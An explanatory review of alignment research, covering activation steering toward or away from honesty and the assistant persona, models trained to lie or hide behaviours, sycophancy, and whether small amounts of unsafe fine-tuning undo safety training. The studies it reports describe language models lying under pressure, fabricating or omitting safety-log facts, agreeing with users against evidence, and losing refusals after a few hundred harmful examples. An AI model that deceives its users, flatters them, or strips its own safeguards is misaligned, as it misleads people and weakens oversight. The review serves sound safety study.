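Most of these experiments start with a well-behaved model. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, report one in which the model's initial behavior could get either better or worse. Their direction runs from role-playing responses to the model's ordinary responses as an assistant. They prompted Qwen3 32B to play a harmful character and gave it harmful requests in nine languages. It gave clear and useful help 51.1% of the time.

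Steering toward the assistant lowered that rate to 22.9%, and steering away raised it to 57.7%. In log-odds, the rate fell by 1.26 and rose by 0.27, respectively. The push toward the assistant was 1.5 times as strong as the push away, but after a proportional adjustment for that difference, steering in the desirable direction still had about three times the effect.

The prompt probably accounts for some of this. It had already moved the model far from its normal role, so further steering in the same direction may have had little effect. The result therefore doesn't show that good behaviour is always easier to induce, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that models become harmful whenever nothing prevents it. OpenAI's work on the toxic persona feature fits the same pattern, since steering away from that feature suppressed misalignment caused by bad training.

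A model's starting point can even depend on the language it responds in. Yoo and colleagues found that in languages with less text on the web, the model's default responses lay further from the assistant end of the English direction. They suggest that a smaller push might therefore be enough to turn the model into another character.

### Steering toward English

If models return to their defaults more easily than they leave them, the same should be true of behaviours that are neither good nor bad, such as the language a model writes in. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) steered seven models between English, Chinese and Spanish, generating about 1.3 million texts in total.

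Srivastav collected activations for thousands of sentences and their translations, found the main directions along which the activations varied, and picked the one that best separated the two languages. This method differs slightly from difference in means. Each experiment covered many layers and steering strengths. An output counted as a success if it scored at least 0.8 for the target language and wasn't too repetitive. The table shows the share of successes across all settings.

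| Model | Other language | Steering away from English | Steering toward English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | Chinese | 28.8% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Chinese | 14.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Chinese | 6.6% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chinese | 13.7% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | Chinese | 20.9% | 34.5% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | Chinese | 11.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | Spanish | 23.2% | 44.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Spanish | 20.2% | 35.9% |

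Steering toward English was easier in all eight settings. Each experiment began with the model writing mainly in the language it was being steered away from, so the difference is unlikely to come from one direction having more room for change. In the smallest Qwen model, unsteered answers contained almost no Chinese when the target was Chinese, and 89% Chinese characters when the target was English. In the settings that Srivastav reports for that model, random pushes of the same size left the language almost unchanged, so general disruption doesn't explain the switch in language.

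The measure favours English in the Chinese experiments because it counts Chinese characters. When the target is English, text that is neither Chinese nor good English could count as a success if it isn't too repetitive. In the Spanish experiments, a program that identifies languages did the scoring, and English still had a success rate a little under twice that of Spanish.

Steering from Chinese to Spanish was not consistently easier or harder than steering from Spanish to Chinese. The asymmetry seems specific to English, probably because these models fall back on it. When Srivastav removed the language component from the last layer of the smallest Qwen model, without steering it toward any language, the share of Chinese characters in its Chinese answers fell from 89% to 18%.

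Desirable behaviour is a finished assistant's default, much as English is here. This analogy suggests that returning to good behaviour should be easier than leaving it, as it was in the experiments on coherence and role-play. The 53-trait map could not have detected this effect because its models started from their defaults, so for most desirable traits there was no return to measure. The analogy is limited because not every default is equally stable. For example, steering for other purposes can accidentally weaken refusals.

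### Preferences in moral dilemmas

Blandfort and colleagues also compared matched pushes in opposite directions where neither direction has to be the good one. They gave models moral dilemmas and pushed them with cues in the prompt rather than by changing activations. When a model already preferred to save one group of people over another, it was generally easier to push it further toward that group than away from it. The strength of the preference correlated modestly with this asymmetry (0.26).

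Averaged over all models and types of cue, the models chose to save the old over the young 33% of the time, which left 67 points of room to move toward the old and 33 toward the young. Cues favouring the old raised the rate by 18 points, to 51%, and cues favouring the young lowered it by 16 points, to 17%. If the available room determined how far a model moves, the first shift should have been about twice the second. In log-odds, the shift toward the young was actually larger, at about 0.88 against 0.75. The models' existing preference seems to have made them more receptive to cues that agreed with it, even though they had less room to move in that direction.

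Part of the reason is that cues sometimes backfired, moving the model in the opposite direction to the one intended. Where a model had a clear preference and the cue had a significant effect, cues against the preference backfired 26.1% of the time, compared with 13.1% for cues that agreed with it. When cues backfired, models that showed their reasoning often mentioned fairness or discrimination, so the cue may have made them more cautious. This resistance may be specific to prompts, because a model can read a prompt and reject it. The backfire rate also varied greatly between models. Without reasoning, three quarters of the significant effects in GPT-5.2 were backfires, compared with 3% in DeepSeek V3.2.

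Models weren't always easier to push toward the option they already preferred. On the test of social bias, the correlation was −0.37, so models with stronger biases tended to be easier to push away from them. For a set of everyday dilemmas, the paper reports −0.36 in one place and 0.07 in another, so the direction is unclear. Across all three tests, the strength of a model's initial preference explained at most 17% of the variation in how lopsided its responses were. Neither the room a model has to move nor a general tendency to stay with what it already prefers can account for the rest.

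## Making models more honest and less honest

A model that gives a wrong answer may be mistaken rather than lying. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, call a model accurate if its beliefs are true, and honest if its statements match its beliefs. They define a belief as an answer the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie.

They test a model by putting it in a situation where a false statement would be useful, then asking it about the same fact several times in neutral terms. They count it as a lie if the model has a settled belief and contradicts it under pressure. The honesty score is 100% minus the rate of lies, so an evasive answer scores as well as a candid one.

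Models have much more room to improve in honesty than in refusal. The ten models listed by Ren and colleagues lied in 27% to 63% of cases. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better, but the lying didn't come from a lack of ability. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). This is probably partly because developers also train models to follow instructions, and the instructions in these tests favour lying.

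Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling Llama 2 to be honest raised its score by 12.2 points in the 7-billion-parameter version and 8.8 in the 13-billion-parameter version. Training the models so that their activations resembled honest ones added 6.6 and 13.1 points, respectively.

### Steering a lying model toward honesty

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) got larger gains in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. Each scenario had two versions, identical except for a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish the model's activations on the two versions, which gave a direction v (of length 1) for honesty and a boundary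 m between honest and dishonest activations.

They steered in three ways. Here h is the activation at one word and ρ = ⟨h, v⟩ is its position along the honesty direction.

1. Uniform steering adds the same multiple of v at every word.
2. Target steering acts only where ρ < m, and moves the activation to a fixed point s on the honest side: h′ = h + (s − ρ)v.
3. Mirror steering also acts only where ρ < m, but moves an activation further the more dishonest it is: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v.

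On 112 new scenarios, Llama 3.3 70B scored 93 out of 100 for honesty when told to be truthful and 24 when told to deflect. With the instruction to deflect still in place, the three methods raised its score to 75, 77 and 62. Qwen3.6 27B's score rose from 31 to 80, 66 and 54. Withholding the truth counted as dishonest, so the models couldn't improve their scores by being evasive.

Herbster and colleagues then applied the same direction to four other kinds of dishonesty in Llama.

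| Setting | What the figures count | Without steering | Target steering | Mirror steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to lie (MASK) | Honest answers | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| A social deduction game (Among Us) | Wins for the honest side | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| Models built to hide a behaviour (AuditBench) | Hidden behaviours found | 42–44% | 83–91% | 83–91% |
| Emergent misalignment | Honest answers on MASK | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

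In the game, two "impostors" have to lie to the other players to win, and the researchers steered only the impostors. In the third setting, an investigating AI used the steering when questioning the model. It found about 85% of the hidden behaviours, compared with about 40% with an earlier honesty-steering tool or none.

In the last setting, training on risky financial advice had lowered the model's honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering raised it well above its original level, even though the steering direction came from the model before this training. Even with its honesty improved, the model remained badly misaligned in other ways. The financial training had raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%, and steering reduced it only to 24.2% or 20.8%.

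The damage to general knowledge depended heavily on the method. Llama's score on a general knowledge test, 82.2% without steering, fell by 3.3 points with mirror steering, about 13 points with uniform steering, and 16.4 points with target steering. Target steering did so much damage because Llama's activations on ordinary questions lie close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it, so the method makes large corrections where none are needed. In Qwen, target steering lowered the score by less than a point.

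This casts some doubt on the 95% win rate, the most striking figure in the table. Herbster and colleagues attribute it to honesty because, they say, target and mirror steering cause no measurable loss of ability. But target steering does cause a measurable loss in Llama, so the impostors may have lost some games by playing badly. The 80% win rate from mirror steering is a safer estimate.

They never tested steering in the opposite direction. Every steering strength they list is zero or positive, and target and mirror steering are designed to leave honest activations unchanged. Only the instruction to deflect was meant to reduce honesty. It lowered Llama's score by 69 points, and steering recovered between 38 and 53 of them. The strengths of an instruction and a change to the activations can't be measured in the same units, so this result can't show which direction is easier. Góral, Winkels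 and Basart (2025) also report only improvements in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*. They spread the steering across a model's layers and raised honesty on MASK in six of seven models.

### Equal pushes toward honesty and deception

In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) pushed Llama 3.1 70B toward both honesty and deception by adding and subtracting the same directions at the same strengths. Some scenarios gave the model a reason to deceive without telling it to. In one, it compiles a factory's safety logs, and reporting an injury would bring heavy fines. Other scenarios included an explicit instruction to be honest or to deceive. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for omission (leaving out the truth) and fabrication (making something up). The table gives average scores for a direction Luikham took from the instructed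 scenarios.

| Scenario | Toward honesty: start, half strength, full strength | Toward deception: start, half strength, full strength |
|---|---|---|
| Tempted, omission | 49.7, 25.6, 17.4 | 49.7, 73.2, 75.5 |
| Tempted, fabrication | 6.2, 1.0, 1.3 | 6.2, 61.4, 84.8 |
| Instructed, omission | 79.9, 67.6, 14.3 | 2.3, 68.1, 82.1 |
| Instructed, fabrication | 91.0, 66.5, 6.9 | 0.4, 44.8, 78.3 |

The first row is the fairest test, because the model started almost exactly in the middle. At half strength, the score moved 24 points both up and down. At full strength, it fell by 32 points and rose by 26. A second direction, taken from the model's uninstructed deception, moved it down by 36 and up by 38. When the score had equal room to move either way, honesty and dishonesty were about equally easy to induce.

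The results for fabrication under temptation are very different. It rose 79 points when pushed up and fell five when pushed down, mostly because the starting score of 6.2 left little room to fall. The rise is still larger in log-odds, roughly 4.4 against 1.6, but a judge's scores aren't probabilities, and the last point or so may be grading noise. Pushing against fabrication at full strength left no less of it than pushing at half strength.

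To get around this, Luikham looked only at scenarios where the model had fabricated an answer. Full-strength steering made 97% of those answers honest. Steering in random directions made 35% of them honest, so some of the fabrications were easy to disrupt.

The instructed scenarios leave room for deception to rise or fall, because a model told to deceive starts with a high rate of deception and one told to be honest starts with a low rate. At half strength, deception was clearly easier to induce than to suppress. At full strength, fabrication fell about as much as it rose (down 84 points, up 78), but omission was still easier to induce (up 80, down 66). With the second direction at full strength, fabrication was easier to suppress (down 53 points, up 22) and omission was easier to induce (up 79, down 40).

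These results all come from one model, which was somewhat easier to push toward deception than toward honesty, mainly for omission and depending on the direction and strength used. The judge sometimes counted an answer as an omission because it left out details the user didn't need, which could exaggerate the effect. But random pushes of the same size barely raised the model's omission scores when it was told to be honest, so vaguer answers can't explain much of the effect.

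### Training models to tell the truth or to lie

*Representation Tuning*, a 2024 course project, was an early attempt to train the same model, Llama 2 13B, to be more honest and, separately, less honest. It trained four versions of the model on the same set of true and false statements. The "truth-tuned" version learned to give right answers, and the "lie-tuned" version learned to give wrong ones. Training adjusted the activations of the "honesty-tuned" version to match an honesty direction, and those of the "dishonesty-tuned" version to match its reverse.

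On simple true-or-false questions, the truth-tuned and honesty-tuned models did slightly better than the original model, which was already good at them. The lie-tuned model learned to reverse its answers, but the dishonesty-tuned one tended to call everything false or choose almost at random. But on everyday moral questions, such as whether to keep a wallet found in the street, the honesty-tuned and dishonesty-tuned models, which were trained on activations, gave the most and least honest answers respectively. The honesty-tuned model also resisted later steering toward dishonesty, unlike the truth-tuned one.

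In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving point out that a model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. It may now believe the sky is green, or it may have learned to give that answer automatically. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to be dishonest, and found only limited evidence in most of them of the hidden beliefs that lying requires. Training that seems to make a model less honest may therefore have made it less accurate instead, which may be easier to do.

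In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) partly avoid this problem by comparing what a model says under pressure with its other statements or its reasoning. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on correct, subtly wrong or badly wrong answers in code, mathematics and medicine. On one test, the original model deceived in 26.9% of cases. Training on correct answers lowered that rate to an average of 23.6%, and training on wrong answers raised it to an average of 29.6%.

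These two shifts are nearly equal, whereas Domingues and colleagues found a fourfold difference for deception. But the test has only about 180 questions, so each shift amounts to five or six answers. The effects look larger on MASK. In one part of it, a copy trained on wrong mathematics scored 34.3% for honesty, and a copy trained on correct mathematics scored 56.9%. That gap combines any drop in honesty from the wrong answers with any gain from the correct ones.

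Small amounts of bad data could also make models less honest. When Hu and colleagues mixed 1% of bad medical answers into ordinary instruction data, Qwen 2.5 7B's honesty score fell by 25% compared with the original model, and by over 30% compared with a copy trained on the instruction data alone. The same share cut Llama's score by only 8%. Since Qwen's drop was larger against the copy than against the original, the ordinary data had apparently made it slightly more honest, although such data often weakens refusals.

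Direct training in honesty can have a large effect when a model starts out dishonest. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published a study of honesty techniques on various deliberately dishonest models. A summary, *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, reports that general honesty training raised honest answers from 27% to 65%. That is a shift of 1.6 in log-odds, slightly more than the 1.4 for insecure code, which is the widest gap Hu and colleagues report between copies trained on good and bad data.

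None of these training experiments is a fully matched comparison. *Representation Tuning* used the same statements in both directions but didn't check what the models believed. Hu and colleagues trained on good and bad work in other subjects, none of it about honesty, and the Anthropic figure covers only improvements in honesty. A proper test would take a model that lies about half the time, train one copy on honest answers and another on lies about the same facts, and then confirm that both copies still knew the truth.

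### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, agreeing with users against the evidence, is closely related to dishonesty. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, tried to reduce it with directions that other researchers had computed for general roles, such as a sceptic, a judge and a devil's advocate. They compared these with a purpose-built direction drawn from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. The test gave the user's opinion on a philosophical question and measured

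log p(answer the user favours) − log p(the other answer).

Before steering, Gemma 2 27B sided with the user 59.7% of the time and Qwen3 32B 84%. Steering with the three sceptical roles lowered this rate, on average, 68% as much as the purpose-built direction did in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen. In Gemma, the sceptic role lowered it by 9.6 points, slightly more than the purpose-built direction did (8.9).

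Steering Gemma the other way, toward a peacekeeper, a pacifist or a collaborator, raised the sycophancy measure by an average of only 0.03, although the model had 40 points of room to become more sycophantic. This is not good evidence that the desirable direction is easier, because the peacekeeper and sceptic roles are separate directions rather than opposites, and one can keep the peace without agreeing. Qwen's high starting rate left little room to rise, and steering it hard toward the pacifist made the model repeat itself.

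Steering in random directions also made Qwen less sycophantic, by 0.76 on average, though the effect varied widely. In the experiments of Korznikov and colleagues, random steering made models comply with harmful requests more often, but those models had refused all such requests before steering. Qwen started near the sycophantic end of its scale, where random steering tended to improve it.

Less agreement doesn't necessarily mean more honesty, because the philosophical questions have no settled answers. When steered toward the sceptic or the judge, Qwen still answered correctly on all 16 factual claims, half of which were true. Kelkar and colleagues didn't test the models' general abilities.

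Chen and colleagues' AI agents trained models to be less deceptive and less sycophantic. For each failure, the researchers chose the small open model with the most room to improve, Gemma 2 2B for deception and Qwen3.5 2B for sycophancy. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and nearly all their methods for sycophancy trained the model on non-sycophantic answers it had written itself. Their score was the share of the possible improvement they achieved, combined across several tests so that failing to improve on any one test made the whole score zero.

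Chen and colleagues used two runs on sycophancy to study how the agents worked. The agents closed 23% and 29% of the headroom in those runs. For all ten failures, the best methods also lowered the models' ability to follow instructions, by around ten points in the case of deception. Nobody had the agents try to make a model more deceptive, so these gains can't be compared with results in the harmful direction.

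In another experiment, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training, to reduce all ten failures at once. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on an automated audit of those failures, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full training. Published training procedures for open models use hundreds of thousands of examples or more, though they also aim at much more than these ten failures. Still, the "asymmetry in investment" that Qi and colleagues described in 2023 may partly reflect how much data developers choose to use, which can be far more than a particular improvement requires.

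## Whether pretraining pulls models back

Developers use a tiny amount of data for safety training compared with pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that this difference makes good behaviour fragile. They compare a fine-tuned model to a stretched spring and divide its elasticity into resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution, meaning the probabilities it gives to different texts. Rebound is a fine-tuned model's tendency to return quickly to that distribution when someone trains it in the opposite direction. The paper won a best-paper award at ACL 2025, a major computational linguistics conference, as the blogger finisky notes in *ACL 2025 Best Paper*.

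If the theory is right, it explains why a little harmful data can undo a lot of safety training. But it predicts a return to the pretraining distribution, not to bad behaviour in particular. A model trained to behave worse than it did after pretraining should also move back toward that distribution, which would improve its behaviour.

### Training as compression

The argument starts from the fact that predicting text and compressing it are the same task. If a model assigns the next token probability p, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to store that token. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Training lowers the average number of bits per token, so a model's loss on a dataset also measures how much the model can compress it.

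Now suppose that one model has to compress two datasets, a large one D₁ (the pretraining text) and a small one D₂ (the alignment data, which developers use to instil desirable traits). The best single distribution for the two together is their average, weighted by size:

p = (|D₁| p₁ + |D₂| p₂) / (|D₁| + |D₂|).

Ji and colleagues derive their result from here with a long calculation, but there is a shorter way to see where it comes from. Since p is already the best distribution for the combined data, a very small change to it leaves the total compressed length almost the same. Any gain on one dataset must therefore cancel a loss on the other:

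|D₁| ΔL₁ + |D₂| ΔL₂ ≈ 0, so ΔL₂ ≈ −(|D₁| / |D₂|) ΔL₁,

where ΔL₁ and ΔL₂ are the changes in average loss per token. With two trillion tokens of pretraining and 20 million tokens of alignment data, the ratio is 100,000. If a disturbance raises the loss on the alignment data by 0.1 bits per token, it lowers the loss on the pretraining data by only a millionth of a bit per token. Both changes come to two million bits in total, but the first could noticeably change how the model behaves and the second would be undetectable.

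In the theorem itself, the disturbance is a third dataset D₃, which is small even compared with the alignment data. Let k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|, and let γ₁ and γ₂ be the compression rates on the first two datasets, adjusted to make them comparable. Lower rates mean a better fit. The theorem states that

dγ₂/dl = Θ(−k · dγ₁/dl), with dγ₁/dl < 0 and dγ₂/dl > 0,

where Θ means "equal apart from a constant factor". As the disturbance grows, the model fits its pretraining data slightly better and its alignment data worse, by about k times as much.

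Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. Both carry the same force, so the stiffer one stretches less. In their formula,

F ∝ |Dᵢ| · ΔD_KL(P_θ ‖ P_Dᵢ),

the size of a dataset takes the place of stiffness, and the change in KL divergence between the model's distribution P_θ and the dataset's distribution takes the place of stretch.

### A ratio without a direction

The theorem depends on simplifying assumptions. Tokens are only 0 or 1. A dataset is a tree of possible sequences, and a model reproduces the tree perfectly down to a depth that increases with the model's size. The datasets are independent of one another. The weights of their sequences all follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few sequences are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues name this last assumption as the main limitation of their theory.

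The most important assumption is probably that the model fits all three datasets at once. In practice, developers train on datasets in sequence, and the most recent data has far more influence than its size would suggest. If a model fitted the combined data, adding a hundred harmful examples to two trillion tokens would change almost nothing. The theorem compares how much the fit to each dataset changes, but it doesn't explain why such a small amount of fine-tuning changes a model so much.

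The theorem also seems to get the direction wrong. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the weights that the three datasets give to the same sequence. When l is close to zero, the definitions give

dγ₂/dl = −E[x₃] · (E[x₂ / (kx₁ + x₂)] − 1/(k + 1)).

For large k, the expression in brackets is about (E[x₂/x₁] − 1)/k. The average ratio of two independent draws from the same distribution is greater than 1 (a ratio of 2 and a ratio of 1/2 average 1.25), so the bracket is positive and γ₂ falls. Under the theorem's assumptions, a little unrelated data therefore makes the model fit its alignment data better and its pretraining data slightly worse. The published proof gets the opposite signs because it replaces kx₁ + x₂ with kx₁, which drops a term as large as the result. In an earlier version of the theorem, both rates changed in the same direction.

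The ratio of k still holds after this correction, since it follows from gains and losses cancelling out. But the cancellation doesn't show which dataset gains, so the claim that models return to pretraining depends on the experiments.

### Training forward and backward

Ji and colleagues tested resistance by fine-tuning three pretrained Llama models on each of three datasets: everyday instructions, truthful answers and safe answers. They saved three checkpoints of each model, one after each third of the data, and had each checkpoint answer new prompts. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones ("forward") and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones ("backward", towards the pretrained model).

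Training backward gave a lower loss than training forward in all 27 comparisons, but the gap varied widely, from 0.0002 to 0.096. For the first two checkpoints of Llama 2 7B on everyday instructions, the loss was 0.1589 backward and 0.2018 forward. For Llama 3 8B on safe answers, it was 0.2097 backward and 0.2156 forward.

A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned more easily, because the two directions used different target texts. The loss has two parts:

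loss = H(target) + KL(target ‖ model).

H is the entropy of the target text, or how unpredictable it is even to a perfect model. Only the second part measures how far the trained model is from its target. If earlier checkpoints write more predictable answers, training on those answers will give a lower loss whatever the model's tendencies. To rule this out, the researchers could have subtracted each target model's loss on its own answers.

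An additional test on Llama 2 7B partly meets this objection because it used KL divergence, which leaves out the entropy. For the first two checkpoints, the divergence was 0.28 backward and 0.46 forward. But the later checkpoint had already been trained on the earlier one's data, while the earlier one had never seen the later data. Returning to a recent state may be easier than reaching a new one, whether or not the recent state is closer to pretraining. The forward direction was also the desirable one for all three datasets, so this experiment can't separate a pull towards pretraining from a pull towards worse behaviour.

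### Faster falls from higher starts

To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models trained on more positive or safe examples started the second stage with higher scores, but their scores fell faster at first, then more slowly as the models neared their pretrained state. Four methods of preference and reinforcement training gave similar results on film reviews.

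Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the decline was initially steeper in the larger ones. It was also steeper with more pretraining, among versions of TinyLlama trained on 2 to 3 trillion tokens. The pretraining result fits the theory, because more pretraining raises k. The model size result is harder to interpret, because larger models may learn more from each example, whichever way the training pushes them.

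Ji and colleagues also counted how many unsafe examples it took to bring a safety-trained model's KL divergence from the original pretrained model below 0.01.

| Safe examples in the first stage | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B: divergence after safe training | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 7B: unsafe examples needed to return | 961 | 844 | 801 | 729 |
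| Gemma 2B: divergence after safe training | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2B: unsafe examples needed to return | 923 | 853 | 709 | 598 |

The comparison between removing and instilling safe behaviour depends heavily on how much redundant safety training came first. In the first column, undoing the safety training took almost as many examples as the training itself. In the last column, safe behaviour appears about 14 to 17 times easier to remove than to instil, mostly because the later safe examples had so little effect. Using ten times as many moved Llama only from 0.21 to 0.27.

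More surprisingly, the models that had moved furthest needed the fewest examples to return. A likely reason is that a model with more safety training assigns lower probability to unsafe answers, and training on less probable answers changes a model more. That would happen even if pretraining had no pull. The test also shows only that a model passes close to its pretrained state on the way from safe to unsafe. The researchers stopped counting at that point, so we can't tell from these figures whether the model would have settled there.

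### Models trained to be worse

The appendix to *Language Models Resist Alignment* includes the reverse test, but only for film reviews. Models trained first on negative reviews and then on positive ones also rebounded, and the larger models rebounded more strongly. So the rebound isn't limited to positive traits. But the result might not carry over to harmful behaviour, since writing a negative film review isn't harmful.

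Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, ran the test on safety and on emergent misalignment. They used pretrained models rather than finished assistants, and first trained them briefly on everyday instructions so that they could answer questions. In the safety experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on 8,192 safe answers and then on as many unsafe ones. In the misalignment experiment, they trained the same two models and the pretrained version of Qwen3 8B on 8,192 pieces of bad advice and then on good advice. They left Qwen3 8B out of the safety experiment because its developer had already built some safety alignment into it.

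Both kinds of model quickly returned to where they started, no matter how long the first stage lasted. The misaligned models needed only a few training steps on good advice, similar to the quick repairs of finished assistants. Unlike Qwen3, Llama and Gemma had no earlier safety training to revive, so their recovery is better evidence that misalignment itself is unstable. The result is based on only 44 test prompts, and a language model graded the answers.

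The experiments can't tell us which direction is faster, because they used different tests and, for two of the models, different learning rates. But they are strong evidence against the idea that pretraining pulls models towards bad behaviour in general. A pretrained model usually complies with harmful requests because it has had little training in refusing them, so a safety-trained model gets worse as it reverts to pretrained behaviour. But a pretrained model also rarely gives malicious advice to people with innocent questions, so reverting improves an emergently misaligned model.

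### A rebound without a spring

Unlike a spring, which returns when released, a fine-tuned model stays as it is until someone trains it again, and in most of these experiments the further training pushed it the opposite way. A fast reversal may therefore come from the new data and the model's current state, without any lasting pull back toward pretraining.

The theory of Huang and colleagues works this way. Let S be the probability that a model gives an acceptable answer. In the simplest case, an answer is a single token and training on one token directly changes only that token's score. A small training step of size η then changes S by

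ΔS = η S(1 − S) · [−S·N₊ + (1 − S)·N₋ + ⟨π₊ − π₋, p⟩].

Here π₊ and π₋ are the model's distributions over acceptable and unacceptable answers, and p is the distribution of the training answers. N₊ and N₋ are the sums of the squared probabilities in π₊ and π₋. Each sum is high when the model has only a few ways of giving that kind of answer. Huang and colleagues call the first two terms in the brackets the rebound force and the last one the driving force.

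Dividing by S(1 − S) gives the change in log-odds. If the training answers are typical of the model's own unacceptable ones (p = π₋), the log-odds change by −ηS(N₊ + N₋). If they are typical of its acceptable ones, the change is +η(1 − S)(N₊ + N₋). Bad answers therefore lower the log-odds in proportion to S, and good ones raise them in proportion to 1 − S. The same imbalance arises when developers train a model on its own filtered answers. Neither expression contains the pretraining distribution. When the training data matches what the model already does, the effects of good and bad answers cancel.

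The full theory covers longer answers and how training on one text affects the model's treatment of another. It assumes that these effects stay fairly stable during fine-tuning. The researchers couldn't measure the forces directly in models of this size, but they did test the prediction that behaviour should be easier to reverse when a model has fewer ways of expressing it.

One study trained models to refuse harmful requests using four sets of answers to the same prompts. The narrowest set repeated a single refusal sentence. The others used ten stock refusals, a range of safe answers written by another model, and those same safe answers rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on more varied answers became safer. Those trained on narrower answers lost their safety faster during a second stage of training, even when they started at the same safety rate, and whether that stage used unsafe answers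 or everyday instructions. Uniformity may make stock refusals easy to teach, but it also seems to make models lose them more easily in later training.

The result with everyday instructions looks like the best evidence for a pull towards pretraining, because that data doesn't encourage unsafe answers. However, the researchers had already used the same collection to prepare the models, so the models may have been returning to that first round of fine-tuning rather than to pretraining. The researchers also reported this test only for models they had made safer. To compare the two directions, they would need to start one model above the pretrained level and another equally far below it in log-odds, then train both on the same unrelated data.

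Huang and colleagues also found that a model can return to its old behaviour while keeping a trace of later training. They took copies of Gemma 2 2B that had learned safe answers and then unlearned them until their safety scores matched the original model's. They then measured the probability these copies gave to the safe answers they had first learned. In one run, the average log-probability per token was −1.38 in the original and −1.04 in the copy with the longest safety training, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 25% and 35% per token. A pull towards pretraining doesn't by itself explain why this trace remained, or why it was larger after longer safety training. Some of the trace may reflect the style of the answers and have little to do with safety.

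These traces probably have practical effects. When the researchers repeated the first stage, models that had spent longer on it the first time relearned the behaviour faster. This was true of safe answers, bad advice, and both kinds of film review. A misaligned model that has been repaired may therefore be easier to misalign again, and a safe model that loses its refusals may regain them more quickly. Zhang and colleagues had found that damage and repair both became harder over repeated rounds, but they measured how much each round changed the model's behaviour, not how quickly.

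### Which training examples undo alignment

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) apply elasticity to individual training examples in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They suggest that a model reverts towards pretraining mainly when it learns from examples whose answers differ greatly from what it would have written. These examples have a large gradient norm, so training on them would change the model's weights a lot.

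They fine-tuned three copies of each of two assistants, using 3,000 examples per copy from a harmless collection of about 15,000 instructions. One copy got the examples with the largest gradients, another got a random selection, and the third got those closest to the median. The table shows the share of harmful requests each copy answered and its KL divergence from the pretrained model and from the original assistant.

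| Assistant | Examples | Harmful requests answered | Divergence from pretrained model | Divergence from original assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B (2.1% at the start) | Largest gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| | Random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| | Middle gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (3.2% at the start) | Largest gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| | Random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
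| | Middle gradients | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

The copies trained on large-gradient examples were the least safe and the closest to the pretrained models, as elasticity predicts. But many of those examples were tasks such as classification, where the correct answer is short and the assistant would normally write a long one. Training on short answers undoes part of the assistant's style, and that alone could bring the model closer to the pretrained one, without any elastic pull.

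Bach and colleagues also checked whether the large gradients lined up with the difference between the pretrained and aligned weights, looking only at the weights that alignment training had changed most. In parts of the last layer, large gradients lined up slightly better than medium-sized ones, with effect sizes between 0.18 and 0.41. For one part of Llama, the average cosines were 0.104 and 0.102, respectively. There was no difference in the middle layers. Bach and colleagues call this preliminary support, which seems fair.

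The selection method is useful even if the explanation is wrong. In a longer test, they trained three assistants in four successive stages, on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Within each batch, the method discards examples with unusually high or low loss, then keeps the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median. Averaged over the four stages, this reduced the share of harmful requests answered from 36.7% to 10.2% in Qwen 2.5 7B, from 44.2% to 18.3% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 16.6% to 6.0% in Qwen3 4B. Performance on the new tasks stayed about the same or improved. The method requires no safety data, but it increases computation by 51%.

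Learning from fewer examples explains at most part of the improvement, because random selection helped much less, leaving Qwen 2.5 at 31.1%. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients made all three assistants safer still, but lowered their scores on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The simplest interpretation is that an assistant loses less safety when training changes it less.

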